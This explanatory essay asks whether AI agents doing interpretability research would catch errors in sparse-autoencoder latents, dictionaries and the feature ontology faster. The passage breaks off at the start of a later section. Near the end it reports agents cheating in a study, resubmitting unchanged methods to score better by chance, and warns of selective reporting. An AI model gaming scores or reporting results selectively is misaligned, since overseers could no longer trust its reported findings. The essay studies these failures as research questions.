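# Would automated research expose errors in interpretability's basic units faster?

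## Features, dictionaries and three ways they can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks work internally. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that turn an input into an answer, and nobody designs the steps in between. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides recovering those steps into three stages: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. According to the paper, when a test fails, either the description or the decomposition needs improving.

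That choice matters more as AI systems take on the work. Language models already write millions of descriptions of network parts, and some now design experiments to test those descriptions. If the parts are wrong, automation could produce a large number of explanations of things the network does not contain. It could also expose the mistake sooner by making it possible to run many more tests.

### Neurons and superposition

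A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and each position in the list is, loosely, a neuron. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate list of activations for every token at every layer. The obvious way to analyze such a network is one neuron at a time. A researcher runs a lot of text through the network, finds the tokens that raise a neuron's activation, and concludes that the neuron detects whatever those tokens have in common.

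This works for some neurons, especially in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. It usually fails in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated.

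The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent internally, such as "this text is in French". There may be far more than a thousand useful features for a layer of a thousand neurons to represent. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network fits them in by representing each feature as a direction in the space of activations, rather than as a single neuron, and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. The toy network takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list of activations h = Wx, and then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

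Three features and two neurons are enough to see how it works. Set b to zero and place the three directions 120 degrees apart, in a triangle, which is one of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the two neurons hold (1, 0). To read a feature back, the network multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds the products, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers A exactly. When A and B are both present, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU the network recovers A and B at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the neurons hold (0, 0), so the network can't recover any of them.

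So the trick works only if features seldom coincide. If each of the three occurs independently in 5 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.7 per cent. If each occurs in half of inputs, two or more coincide in half. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence when they trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two neurons. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Larger layers can store far more features this way, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

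The first neuron in the example has a value of 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is. Anyone who studied only that neuron would find the three features mixed together, although each has a clean direction. This is why researchers moved from studying neurons to studying directions.

This step has less support than it may seem to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because polysemanticity can also arise in a network that has enough neurons for every feature. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues wanted a definition that would count "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture. They used "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate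 a neuron", and conceded that this was slightly circular.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the right parts are directions, someone has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the standard form. With h for the activations and z for the sparse code, it comes to three lines:

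z = ReLU(W₁(h − b₀) + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activations h into z, a much longer list in which most entries should be zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions, one for each active latent, weighted by how active the latent is. The full set of directions is the dictionary. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses one dictionary of 131,000 latents for a single layer, and in all its dictionaries fewer than 60 latents are active at a time.

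Training minimizes the loss L. Its first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, so it rewards accuracy. The second term is the sum of the values in z multiplied by λ, so it rewards rebuilding each activation from few latents at low strength. Raising λ increases sparsity but reduces accuracy. Counting the active latents would express the aim more directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. Designers also usually fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink all the values in z and stretch the directions to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the code any sparser.

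The three-feature example shows why the method can succeed. A dictionary with the directions of A, B and C rebuilds "B alone" using one latent at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary that follows the neurons, with one latent for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative, needs 0.5 of one latent and 0.87 of another, for a penalty of 1.37λ. The loss is therefore lower for the dictionary that matches the directions the network uses.

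Latents do not always match the network's features. Suppose A and B appear together in most texts. Rebuilding the pair from separate latents requires strength 1 from each, for a penalty of 2λ. But A and B add up to the direction (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1, so a fourth latent pointing that way rebuilds the pair for a penalty of λ. The lower penalty favors an "A-and-B" latent, although the network, by construction, stores only A, B and C. The loss does not take into account what the network later does with its activations. Papers commonly call latents "features" too, which assumes that the two match.

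To explain a whole behaviour, researchers also have to describe how the parts affect one another, and they call such an account a circuit. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A well-known example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) together continue patterns from earlier in the prompt. Some newer circuits use latents as nodes and show how each affects the next to produce a particular answer, so any errors in the latents carry over into the circuit.

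### How machines label latents

An SAE delivers directions without names. People named the first ones by reading the texts that activated them, which is hopeless for a dictionary with 131,000 entries. The standard automated method goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who had OpenAI's GPT-4 label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Later groups adapted it to latents. It has four steps:

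1. Run a large body of text through the network and record where the latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. Show a language model some of the passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and have it write a short label. Paulo and colleagues showed 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
3. Give a model the label, without the real activations, and have it predict how strongly the latent responds to each token in a set of passages.
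4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score near 1 means that the label predicts the latent well, and a score near 0 that it predicts nothing.

When OpenAI announced the work, it reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, and acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Price soon stopped being an obstacle. EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper by Paulo and colleagues, put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

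A label depends heavily on which passages the model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that the most strongly activating passages produce specific labels that miss the latent's weaker responses, while an even spread over all strengths can produce labels too broad to mean much. They also changed the test so that a model predicts from the label whether a given passage activates the latent at all. A typical latent is active in fewer than one context in 10,000, so a good label must also predict when it is inactive.

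Either way, the score compares a label only with activations. OpenAI illustrated what this misses with a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or keeping count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score well in both cases.

The labelling model in this pipeline works from whatever passages it receives, whereas an AI research agent chooses its own experiments. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that maintains several rival labels for each latent. For every label, it writes twelve texts that should activate the latent and twelve closely matched texts that should not, runs them all through the network, scores the label on seven measures, and revises it where it scored worst. If two quite different labels have similar support,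 the agent reports the latent as polysemantic. For one latent, the single-pass label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the agent's revisions all converged on informal French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64 per cent of latents with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the last on only 60 latents. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each original label competed against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance. Individual cases like the French one are better evidence that the experiments help. The agent can vary the texts and optionally turn a latent up or down to see how the output changes, but it doesn't change the dictionary.

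### Three errors in one latent

Suppose that an SAE yields a latent and the pipeline labels it "cat". There are three different ways for that to be a mistake.

The mildest is a **label error**, where the unit is sound but its description is wrong. A latent labelled "cat" might respond to any household pet, or only to the word "cat" and never to "kitten". Han and colleagues, who built another labelling agent called SAGE, found a real case in the language model Qwen3-4b. One latent had been labelled as English negative contractions with "n't". It responds to "can't", but test sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it. A new label fixed the error, and testing the "cat" latent on a few sentences about kittens, dogs and lions would allow the same fix.

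A **dictionary artifact** is a latent that reflects how the dictionary was trained rather than how the network computes. Its label may still be accurate. For example, a latent may respond to all cats and nothing else, even though the network has no separate quantity for cats. The network might instead represent "animal" and "lives indoors", which occur together so often that the sparsity penalty favoured a latent for the pair, as with A and B above. More test sentences cannot reveal this, because the latent does respond to cats, but other experiments might. Barez and colleagues recommend removing the latent's contribution to see whether the concept disappears from the network's output, activating it alone to see whether the concept appears, and checking that nothing else changes. Researchers can also retrain the dictionary from a different random start to see whether the latent returns; according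 to the survey, often fewer than half of latents do. (Instability is one of several known artifacts. Another is feature absorption, where a specific latent keeps a general one from activating.) None of these checks is decisive. For example, activating the cat latent would presumably make the network write about cats even if the latent were an artifact, because it would push the activations towards "animal" and "lives indoors" at once.

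The third possibility is an **ontology error**. The ontology is the assumption about what kind of thing the network's parts are, in this case sparse linear features joined into circuits. If that assumption is wrong, no better label or dictionary of the same kind would fix the error. For instance, the network might place animals on a curved surface where position reflects size, tameness and kinship together, with cats in one patch. An SAE trained on those activations would still return latents. One would cover the part of the patch with house cats and its neighbour the part with lynxes, and both might get plausible labels and shift the output in the expected direction. A second training run would divide the surface differently, and no list of separate directions, however well labelled, would show that the surface exists.

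Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which networks represent things in ways that single directions describe badly. They conclude that the linear picture is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. An ontology error could therefore be partial, with directions being the right unit for some concepts but not others.

A failed test seldom shows which error caused it. Suppose the "cat" latent also responds to diesel engines. The label may have been too narrow, and "purring" would cover both. The dictionary may have fused two features that the network keeps apart. Or directions may be the wrong thing to look for in this part of the network. A labeller that can only reword will settle on "cats and diesel engines", and its score will go up. The agent of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando might instead flag the latent as polysemantic. That would at least suggest a problem with the unit,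 but the flag would look the same whether the dictionary was bad or directions were the wrong thing to look for. Automation allows more tests of every sort, but whether it exposes errors in interpretability's basic units faster depends on which of these three errors the tests can detect.

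## The worry: automation multiplies a mistaken decomposition

A wrong ontology undermines every label and circuit that researchers express in its terms, whereas a wrong label misdescribes only one latent. Automation can produce millions of these labels and circuits, and the amplification worry is that this output will make the mistaken ontology harder to detect and give up.

Several researchers hold parts of this view, and Barez and colleagues come closest to the whole. They warn that a model that writes explanations can repeat its systematic errors across every latent it analyzes, whereas human investigators are somewhat independent of one another. They also describe a feedback loop in which developers use automated interpretability to improve models and then use those models for interpretability, so existing errors may grow stronger while the scores improve. Both warnings concern the model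 that writes the explanations. Separately, they point out that an SAE is only a stand-in for the network and may contain features and circuits that the network lacks, and that this problem grows more serious as the field relies more on such stand-ins.

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was giving his own views, questions whether features are the right basic units. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that a network's whole computation comes down to directions that each mean something on their own. A part of a network that worked like a program's loop counter, for example, would do a definite job but correspond to nothing in the input, so a labeller that reads activating texts would probably misdescribe it. Smith argues that common research methods assume the stronger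 claim even though few researchers might defend it, and that early successes have drawn a large share of the field's talent and resources towards finding features. If this view of networks is too restrictive, he expects scale to bring limited gains at best.

The concern also exists outside interpretability. Mind Matters' *If AI Speeds Up Science, Does It Risk Squashing Some Parts?* (2024) quotes researchers Messeri and Crockett, who warn that AI tools could help a few methods and questions crowd out the rest. Science would then be more vulnerable to errors, and scientists would believe they understand more than they do.

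None of these works makes the full argument about automation and units, but their parts fit together.

### How the mistake would compound

1. A public dictionary becomes the standard input. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, for instance, provides ready-made dictionaries for the company's Gemma models, which saves researchers from training their own. A public website called Neuronpedia catalogues the latents.
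2. Researchers set agents to find or label latents in that dictionary. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando expect agents like theirs to benefit as dictionaries grow, and suggest using them to re-evaluate collections such as Neuronpedia's.
3. The scores take the latents for granted. In a test that EleutherAI calls fuzzing, a model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges from the label whether the marks are in the right places. In the standard pipeline that Barez and colleagues describe, a low score leads the system to reject the label and investigate again, with the same dictionary.
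4. Later work builds on the results. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes agents that explain a model's decision to an expert such as a doctor, partly in terms of SAE latents, and permanently modify the model if the expert finds a mistake. Errors in the units could then lead to errors in the model itself. Barez acknowledges that the limitations of latents may require rethinking the basis of these explanations.
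5. Changing the units costs more each year. Latent 62610 in one Gemma Scope dictionary represents "cat", but the number means nothing in any other dictionary. Researchers who switched to another decomposition would have to replace the labels, along with any benchmarks and tools that refer to them.

Public dictionaries, labelling agents and label scores already exist. Permanent edits by agents are still only a proposal, and the idea that switching to a new decomposition gets harder over time is a conjecture. The labels would be easy to replace because automated labelling is now so cheap. If researchers do get stuck with a bad decomposition, it will more likely be because tools, benchmarks and careers depend on it.

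### Tasks that presuppose their answer

An agent that works inside a dictionary might still notice that something is wrong with the dictionary, but whether it can report the problem depends on the task.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find latents. Each of its 20 tasks gives the agent a concept, such as "cat", "Portuguese" or "earnings reports", and access to a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents. The agent writes test sentences, sees which latents they activate, compares candidates and submits the number of one latent. It has no way to answer that no latent represents the concept.

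The scoring rests on the same assumption. For each concept, the designers chose an "Expert" latent from the same dictionary, in some cases by adopting one that Neuronpedia already recommended. One of the three scores compares how prominently the two latents respond to texts that express the concept:

Rank = 100 × 2r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

Here r₁ is the Expert latent's average rank when all latents are sorted by strength of response, and r₂ is the submitted latent's average rank. An agent that submits the Expert latent gets 100, even if that latent corresponds to nothing the network uses. The other two scores measure how well the submitted latent separates texts with the concept from texts without it, and how strongly the latent's direction steers the model's output towards the concept.

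All ten agents scored below the Expert latents overall. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to a gap in the agents' abilities, which is probably mostly right. But the Expert latents averaged 98.9 out of 100 for separating texts and only 57.8 for steering. Steering may be a crude test. It's also possible that some of these concepts don't correspond to a single direction in the network, but an agent that suspected this would still have to submit a number.

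An example from *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, shows how misleading such scores could be. Imagine a network that processes blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read color and shape separately. Its features are blue, red, square and circle. According to the post, an SAE with four latents would instead learn one latent for each combination, for the same reason that the sparsity penalty favored the "A-and-B" latent. (This is a theoretical argument, not an experimental result.)

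Tan and colleagues' separation score is 100 × (2p − 1), where p is the probability that a random example with the concept activates the latent more strongly than a random example without it, with ties counting as half. Of those four latents, the one matching "blue square" responds to every example with that concept and to nothing else, so p is 1 and the score is 100. The best latent for "blue" responds to half of the blue shapes and to no red ones. If all four combinations are equally common, p is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the score is 50. "Blue square" therefore looks perfectly represented and "blue" poorly represented, which is the opposite of how the network works.

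Tan and colleagues set out to measure how well agents use an SAE, and a fixed dictionary is reasonable for that. They also list searches without preset concepts as future work. The danger arises if developers use scores like these to train or select the agents that are supposed to find errors in dictionaries. Allowing "none" as an answer would help. Designers could test this by deleting the relevant latents from a copy of the dictionary and checking whether agents report the gap. But to find out whether agents can recognize that latents are the wrong kind of unit, designers would need a network whose real parts they already know.

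Work on circuits has a similar problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes as given the list of components other researchers have identified in a circuit and explains them. A second model scores the agent by matching each explanation to one of the descriptions in the paper that identified the circuit, so the agent can lose marks for correctly rejecting a published description.

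Haklay and colleagues found a case where this matters. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. The case also counts somewhat against the worry, because automated experiments helped expose a doubtful claim. But doubting the head's label did not require anyone to question whether attention heads were the right units.

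### More errors, or errors that are harder to notice

If the ontology is wrong, automation will produce more errors of the same kind. Smith gives a small example with three colors and three shapes, where an overly large dictionary could learn nine combinations instead of six features. Now suppose the network in the Apollo example distinguishes ten colors, ten shapes and ten sizes. It needs 30 features, but a dictionary of combinations needs 1,000 latents. Agents could label all 1,000 accurately, and the resulting catalogue would look far more detailed than a correct list of 30.

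But the number of errors matters less than it seems, because all 1,000 labels depend on one mistake. A convincing demonstration that the network handles color, shape and size separately would undermine them all, and little human time would have been wasted on them. The worry is a good argument against automation only if the extra output also makes the mistake harder to notice, or harder to act on once noticed.

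Automation could multiply a mistaken decomposition because a bad decomposition can look good when latents are examined one at a time. The Apollo post describes a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 simple functions, each spread over ten neurons. Later layers might use only one direction from each group of ten, but a dictionary would probably return others. The texts that activate those latents would still tend to share a subject, so the labels would look fairly sensible. The problem would show up in the connections to the next layer, which would be extremely complicated. Labeling single latents doesn't require an agent to examine those connections, so it could miss the problem.

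High scores could also reassure people who ought to be checking. Barez and colleagues warn that automated analyses can look rigorous while being incomplete, partly because language models may report positive results selectively. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that in many settings the scores fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones, so they deserve less trust than they tend to get.

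### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

One natural safeguard is to have many agents check the same decomposition. How much this helps depends on whether they make their mistakes independently.

Suppose a dictionary has a 50 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, each agent would miss such a flaw half the time, and no agent raises false alarms. If one agent finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 33 per cent. If ten independent agents find nothing, it falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose instead that 30 per cent of serious flaws are of a kind no agent can recognize, and that the agents miss the rest independently, with each agent still missing half of all flaws overall. If ten agents then find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 23 per cent, and a thousand agents finding nothing would reduce it no further.

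Agents built on similar models are likely to share some blind spots. Their training data overlaps heavily and presumably includes much of the same interpretability literature, in which sparse linear features are a standard unit. When the evidence is ambiguous, they may therefore choose the same familiar explanation. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, had memorized published findings for at least one of their six tasks, and that it could guess others from superficial cues. If two agents remember the same paper, neither their agreement with each other nor their agreement with the published answer is further evidence for the paper's claim.

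Models differ in how they investigate. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared about 80 candidate latents per task on average, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared about 20 but wrote more test sentences. This variety should help agents catch one another's mistakes in choosing latents. But every agent searched the same dictionaries through the same interface, so any errors in the dictionaries would have affected even agents that made completely different mistakes in choosing latents.

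As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues propose generating each explanation several times, possibly with different models, and reviewing the cases where the results conflict. This has the same limitation. It should catch many label errors, but to expose an ontology error, researchers would probably need to vary the decomposition as well as the model that interprets it.

### What the worry predicts

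If the amplification worry is right, it should have consequences that researchers can observe:

- Label scores and the number of labelled latents should rise without matching progress on tests that don't depend on the dictionary, such as predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.
- Researchers who use outside controls or try a different decomposition should discover most of the serious flaws in dictionaries, while work that only labels latents should discover few.
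- Agents that receive a dictionary with a deliberately planted flaw should usually label its latents without objecting, even when the task lets them reject it. Different models should also miss the same flaws more often than independent errors would explain.
- After someone publishes a serious flaw, researchers should keep using the affected dictionaries for a long time because so much other work depends on them.

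Some of these observations would be ambiguous. Label scores could rise without wider progress because accurate labels aren't very useful, and researchers might keep a flawed dictionary because they have nothing better. The planted-flaw experiment is easier to interpret, since the experimenter knows what is wrong and can count how many agents notice. If agents regularly rejected bad units without a hint, that would be strong evidence against the worry, especially if adding more agents kept exposing flaws that earlier ones had missed.

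## The reply: cheap labour finds the mistake sooner

An agent that can write a label can also try to refute it, retrain the dictionary, or start again with a different kind of unit. The amplification worry depends on most of the new labour going into labelling instead. These other jobs are slow when people do them. Haklay and colleagues describe human expertise as a bottleneck in interpretability, because someone has to form each hypothesis, design the experiments and refine the conclusions. If agents ease that constraint, a mistaken decomposition might be discarded sooner, even if its units are labelled faster than before.

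Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, estimate that one AI researcher costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees, whereas they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, an hour of human work costs as much as about 37 hours of AI work, although the AI researchers' experiments also need computing time.

### Three uses for cheap labour

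The most obvious use of automated researchers is to attempt more refutations. Every label and circuit implies predictions about unexamined cases, and a person studying latents by hand has time to check only a few. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) presents a system for interpretability research in which one agent specializes in such checks. When an experiment supports a conclusion, this agent tests whether the conclusion still holds with other methods, datasets or models.

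One of the system's findings illustrates a risky prediction. A single attention head in the small language model Pythia-1B seemed to help the model report what another person believes. If so, switching the head off should damage those answers and little else, and either part of that prediction could have failed. With the head off, accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs fell from 86 to 34 per cent, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

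Agents could also expose dictionary artifacts sooner, because many of the known checks are repetitive. At EleutherAI's reported price, labelling a dictionary of 131,000 latents costs about $114. A research group could therefore afford to label ten retrained versions of the same dictionary and see which latents reappear. It could also label a dictionary trained on a random network as a control. Agents don't reduce the cost of the GPU time needed to train these dictionaries.

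The most ambitious use is to compare rival decompositions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of a language model's neurons form as sparse a set of units as SAE latents do. To test how widely such a result holds, a group might compare five kinds of unit at four sizes, with five random starts, in six layers of three models, for a total of 1,800 runs. If each run needed one hour of attention, the labour would cost $270,000 at the human rate and $7,200 at the agent rate. Few groups would spend $270,000 to check an assumption that most of their colleagues already accept.

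### How many tests it takes

Suppose that a dictionary has a serious flaw, and that any one test exposes it with probability p. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of n tests exposes the flaw is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that they all miss it. Nobody has measured p for flaws of this kind, so all the numbers here are assumptions. With p = 0.02, ten tests expose the flaw 18 per cent of the time and a hundred tests 87 per cent. Discovery becomes more likely than not after 35 tests. A group that manages ten tests a month would take three and a half months to get there, while one whose agents run a hundred a month would take less than two weeks.

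Extra labour matters most when the flaw is hard to find. If each test has a probability p = 0.2 of finding it, ten tests would find it 89 per cent of the time, and people could run that many without agents. If p = 0.002, a hundred tests would find it only 18 per cent of the time, but a thousand would find it 86 per cent of the time.

All this assumes that some available test can detect the flaw. Suppose that 40 per cent of serious flaws are undetectable by any test the agents can conceive. With p = 0.02 for the rest, the chance of discovery is 52 per cent after a hundred tests, and unlimited further testing would raise it by only 8 points, to 60 per cent. Reducing the undetectable share from 40 to 20 per cent would add 17 points with no extra tests. After a certain amount of testing, then, adding a new kind of test improves the chance of discovery more than running another thousand of the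 old kind.

Agents don't seem to vary their approach much unless someone makes them. Chen and colleagues had agents invent training methods to correct faults in language models. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98 per cent of the methods relied on the same basic technique. For power seeking, the figure was 95 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each fault. Much of the dominant literature in interpretability is about sparse features. If a hundred tests were really ten designs with trivial variations, the chance of exposing the flaw in the example would be 18 per cent rather than 87.

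Agents can be pushed to produce more varied methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41, so the agents were at least as original as people even without this requirement. The more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in a separate audit one did much better than its conventional counterpart and the other did worse.

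Wang and colleagues gave their agents a map of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields. Without the map, the agents drew on a narrower range of knowledge as they generated more hypotheses. Both results suggest that designers can reduce the invisible share, but we can't tell from either how much would remain, because an unusual idea doesn't necessarily expose a flaw.

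### False alarms

Tests can also raise false alarms. Suppose that agents run 500 tests on the flawed dictionary, again with p = 0.02, and that 5 per cent of the tests that expose nothing real raise a false alarm. The tests will produce about 10 true refutations and about 25 false ones, so only 29 per cent of the reported refutations will be true. A campaign of automated refutation would test more relationships with less preselection, and more teams would chase statistically significant results. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) argues that both conditions make a finding less likely to be true.

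The remedy is to repeat the test behind every reported refutation. Suppose a repeat confirms a true refutation 80 per cent of the time (its power) and a false one 5 per cent of the time. Then 8 of the 10 true refutations and roughly 1 of the 25 false ones are confirmed, so the share that are true rises to about 87 per cent. Each confirmation multiplies the odds that a refutation is true by 0.8/0.05, or 16. A second repeat would raise the share to 99 per cent but lose more of the true refutations.

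Repeats also help to show whether the dictionary has a flaw. A sound dictionary would produce 25 false alarms from 500 tests, but only about one would recur when those tests were repeated. With the flawed dictionary, about nine alarms would recur.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out a more general version for medical research. If at least r out of n studies support a claim, the probability that the claim is true is

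R·B(1 − β, r, n) / [R·B(1 − β, r, n) + B(α, r, n)]

Here R is the odds that the claim is true before anyone tests it, 1 − β is the power of each study, and α is its false alarm rate. B(p, r, n) is the chance of at least r positive results in n studies if each is positive with probability p. If studies have 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a claim with prior odds of 0.1 has a 90 per cent chance of being true when at least three of ten studies support it. With prior odds of 0.0001, the same support gives it less than a 1 per cent chance. Agents that guess wildly about what might be wrong with a dictionary will therefore need many more repeats than agents that start from plausible guesses.

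The calculation depends on independent studies, adequate power and complete reporting, and automated research could lack all three. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2015) found that replication gradually separates true hypotheses from false ones, but that whatever makes the original findings unreliable affects the replications too. Suppose half of the 25 false alarms come from a bug in software that every agent uses. Those alarms would all survive the repeat, and the share of surviving findings that are true would be 38 per cent instead of 87. Repeats are therefore much more informative if they use different code, different texts and preferably a different model.

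Selective reporting is a risk too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 agent runs they examined, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance. An agent that reran a test 14 times and reported only the most damaging result would have about an even chance of producing a false refutation. Chen and colleagues also had each agent write up its method before seeing any results, and froze the text. The same rule would suit refutation, because an agent would have to state in advance which result would count against the dictionary.

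Once tests are cheap, most of the money goes to human checking. If each of the 500 tests takes two agent-hours, the whole set costs $4,000 in model fees. Having a person spend an eight-hour day checking each of the 35 reported refutations costs $42,000. Repeating those 35 tests automatically would add $280 in fees, but it would cut the reports to about nine and the cost of human checking to about $11,000. Agents might take over more of the checking, but someone would have to check the agents too. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker calls for agents that evaluate interpretability findings and admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate those agents.

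### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose a researcher predicts that switching off the "cat" latent will stop a network from writing about cats. The prediction assumes that the label fits the latent, that the latent matches something the network uses, that the network uses directions to represent such things, and that switching off the latent works as intended. If the network still writes about cats each time the experiment is repeated, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the repeats don't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

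People tend to blame whichever assumption is easiest to replace, and the ontology is the hardest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 failed to detect the effect that the aether should have had, but Einstein did not publish special relativity until 1905. In between, some physicists kept the aether by proposing that objects shrink as they move through it. Repeating the experiment a thousand times would have made the anomaly more certain but would not have supplied the theory that replaced the aether.

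To find out which assumption is at fault, researchers can change one while holding the others fixed:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Evidence for the error |
|---|---|---|
| The label | The latent, the dictionary and the kind of unit | A different label predicts the result: label error |
| The dictionary | The concept, the labelling method and the kind of unit | The failure disappears in most other dictionaries: dictionary artifact |
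| The kind of unit | The concept, the network and the test | All the dictionaries fail, but another kind of unit succeeds: ontology error |

Researchers can also check a latent's label against a score that doesn't depend on it. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes ways to score how interpretable a latent is without first having a model describe it in words. If a latent scores well this way but badly with its label, the label is probably wrong.

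The dictionary is harder to vary properly, because a new random start isn't always enough. The "A-and-B" latent, for instance, could reappear in every dictionary trained with the same sparsity penalty. A researcher who changed only the random start might wrongly conclude that the latent was real or, if its predictions kept failing, that directions were the wrong kind of unit. The comparison has to include different training objectives as well as different starts.

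Comparing different kinds of unit requires a test that doesn't depend on any one kind, so the prediction should concern the network's behaviour rather than a particular latent. Haklay and colleagues propose a check for descriptions of network components that could serve as this test. If two components really do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the network. The check requires no expert judgement, so agents could run it at scale, and in principle it might work for latents as well as attention heads. The rival units also need equal tuning, because years of work have gone into tuning SAEs and an untuned alternative could lose for that reason alone.

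Checking ten labels, ten dictionaries and three kinds of unit takes 23 comparisons for a single failed prediction, before any repeats. Few people would do that for one latent among 131,000. Cheap labour would let researchers diagnose failures that they now explain away, which is probably the best argument for it.

Wang and colleagues' system partly does this. When a result proves unreliable, an agent uses a second model's review to decide whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. The system has no separate option for revising the units. A hypothesis could in principle propose new ones, but the agents run their experiments with a library of 32 established methods, which makes it easier to revise a claim about attention heads than to question whether heads are the right parts to study.

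### Two tests of automated research

Whether agents would use such a design well depends on how they handle research in general, and two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence on that. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model.

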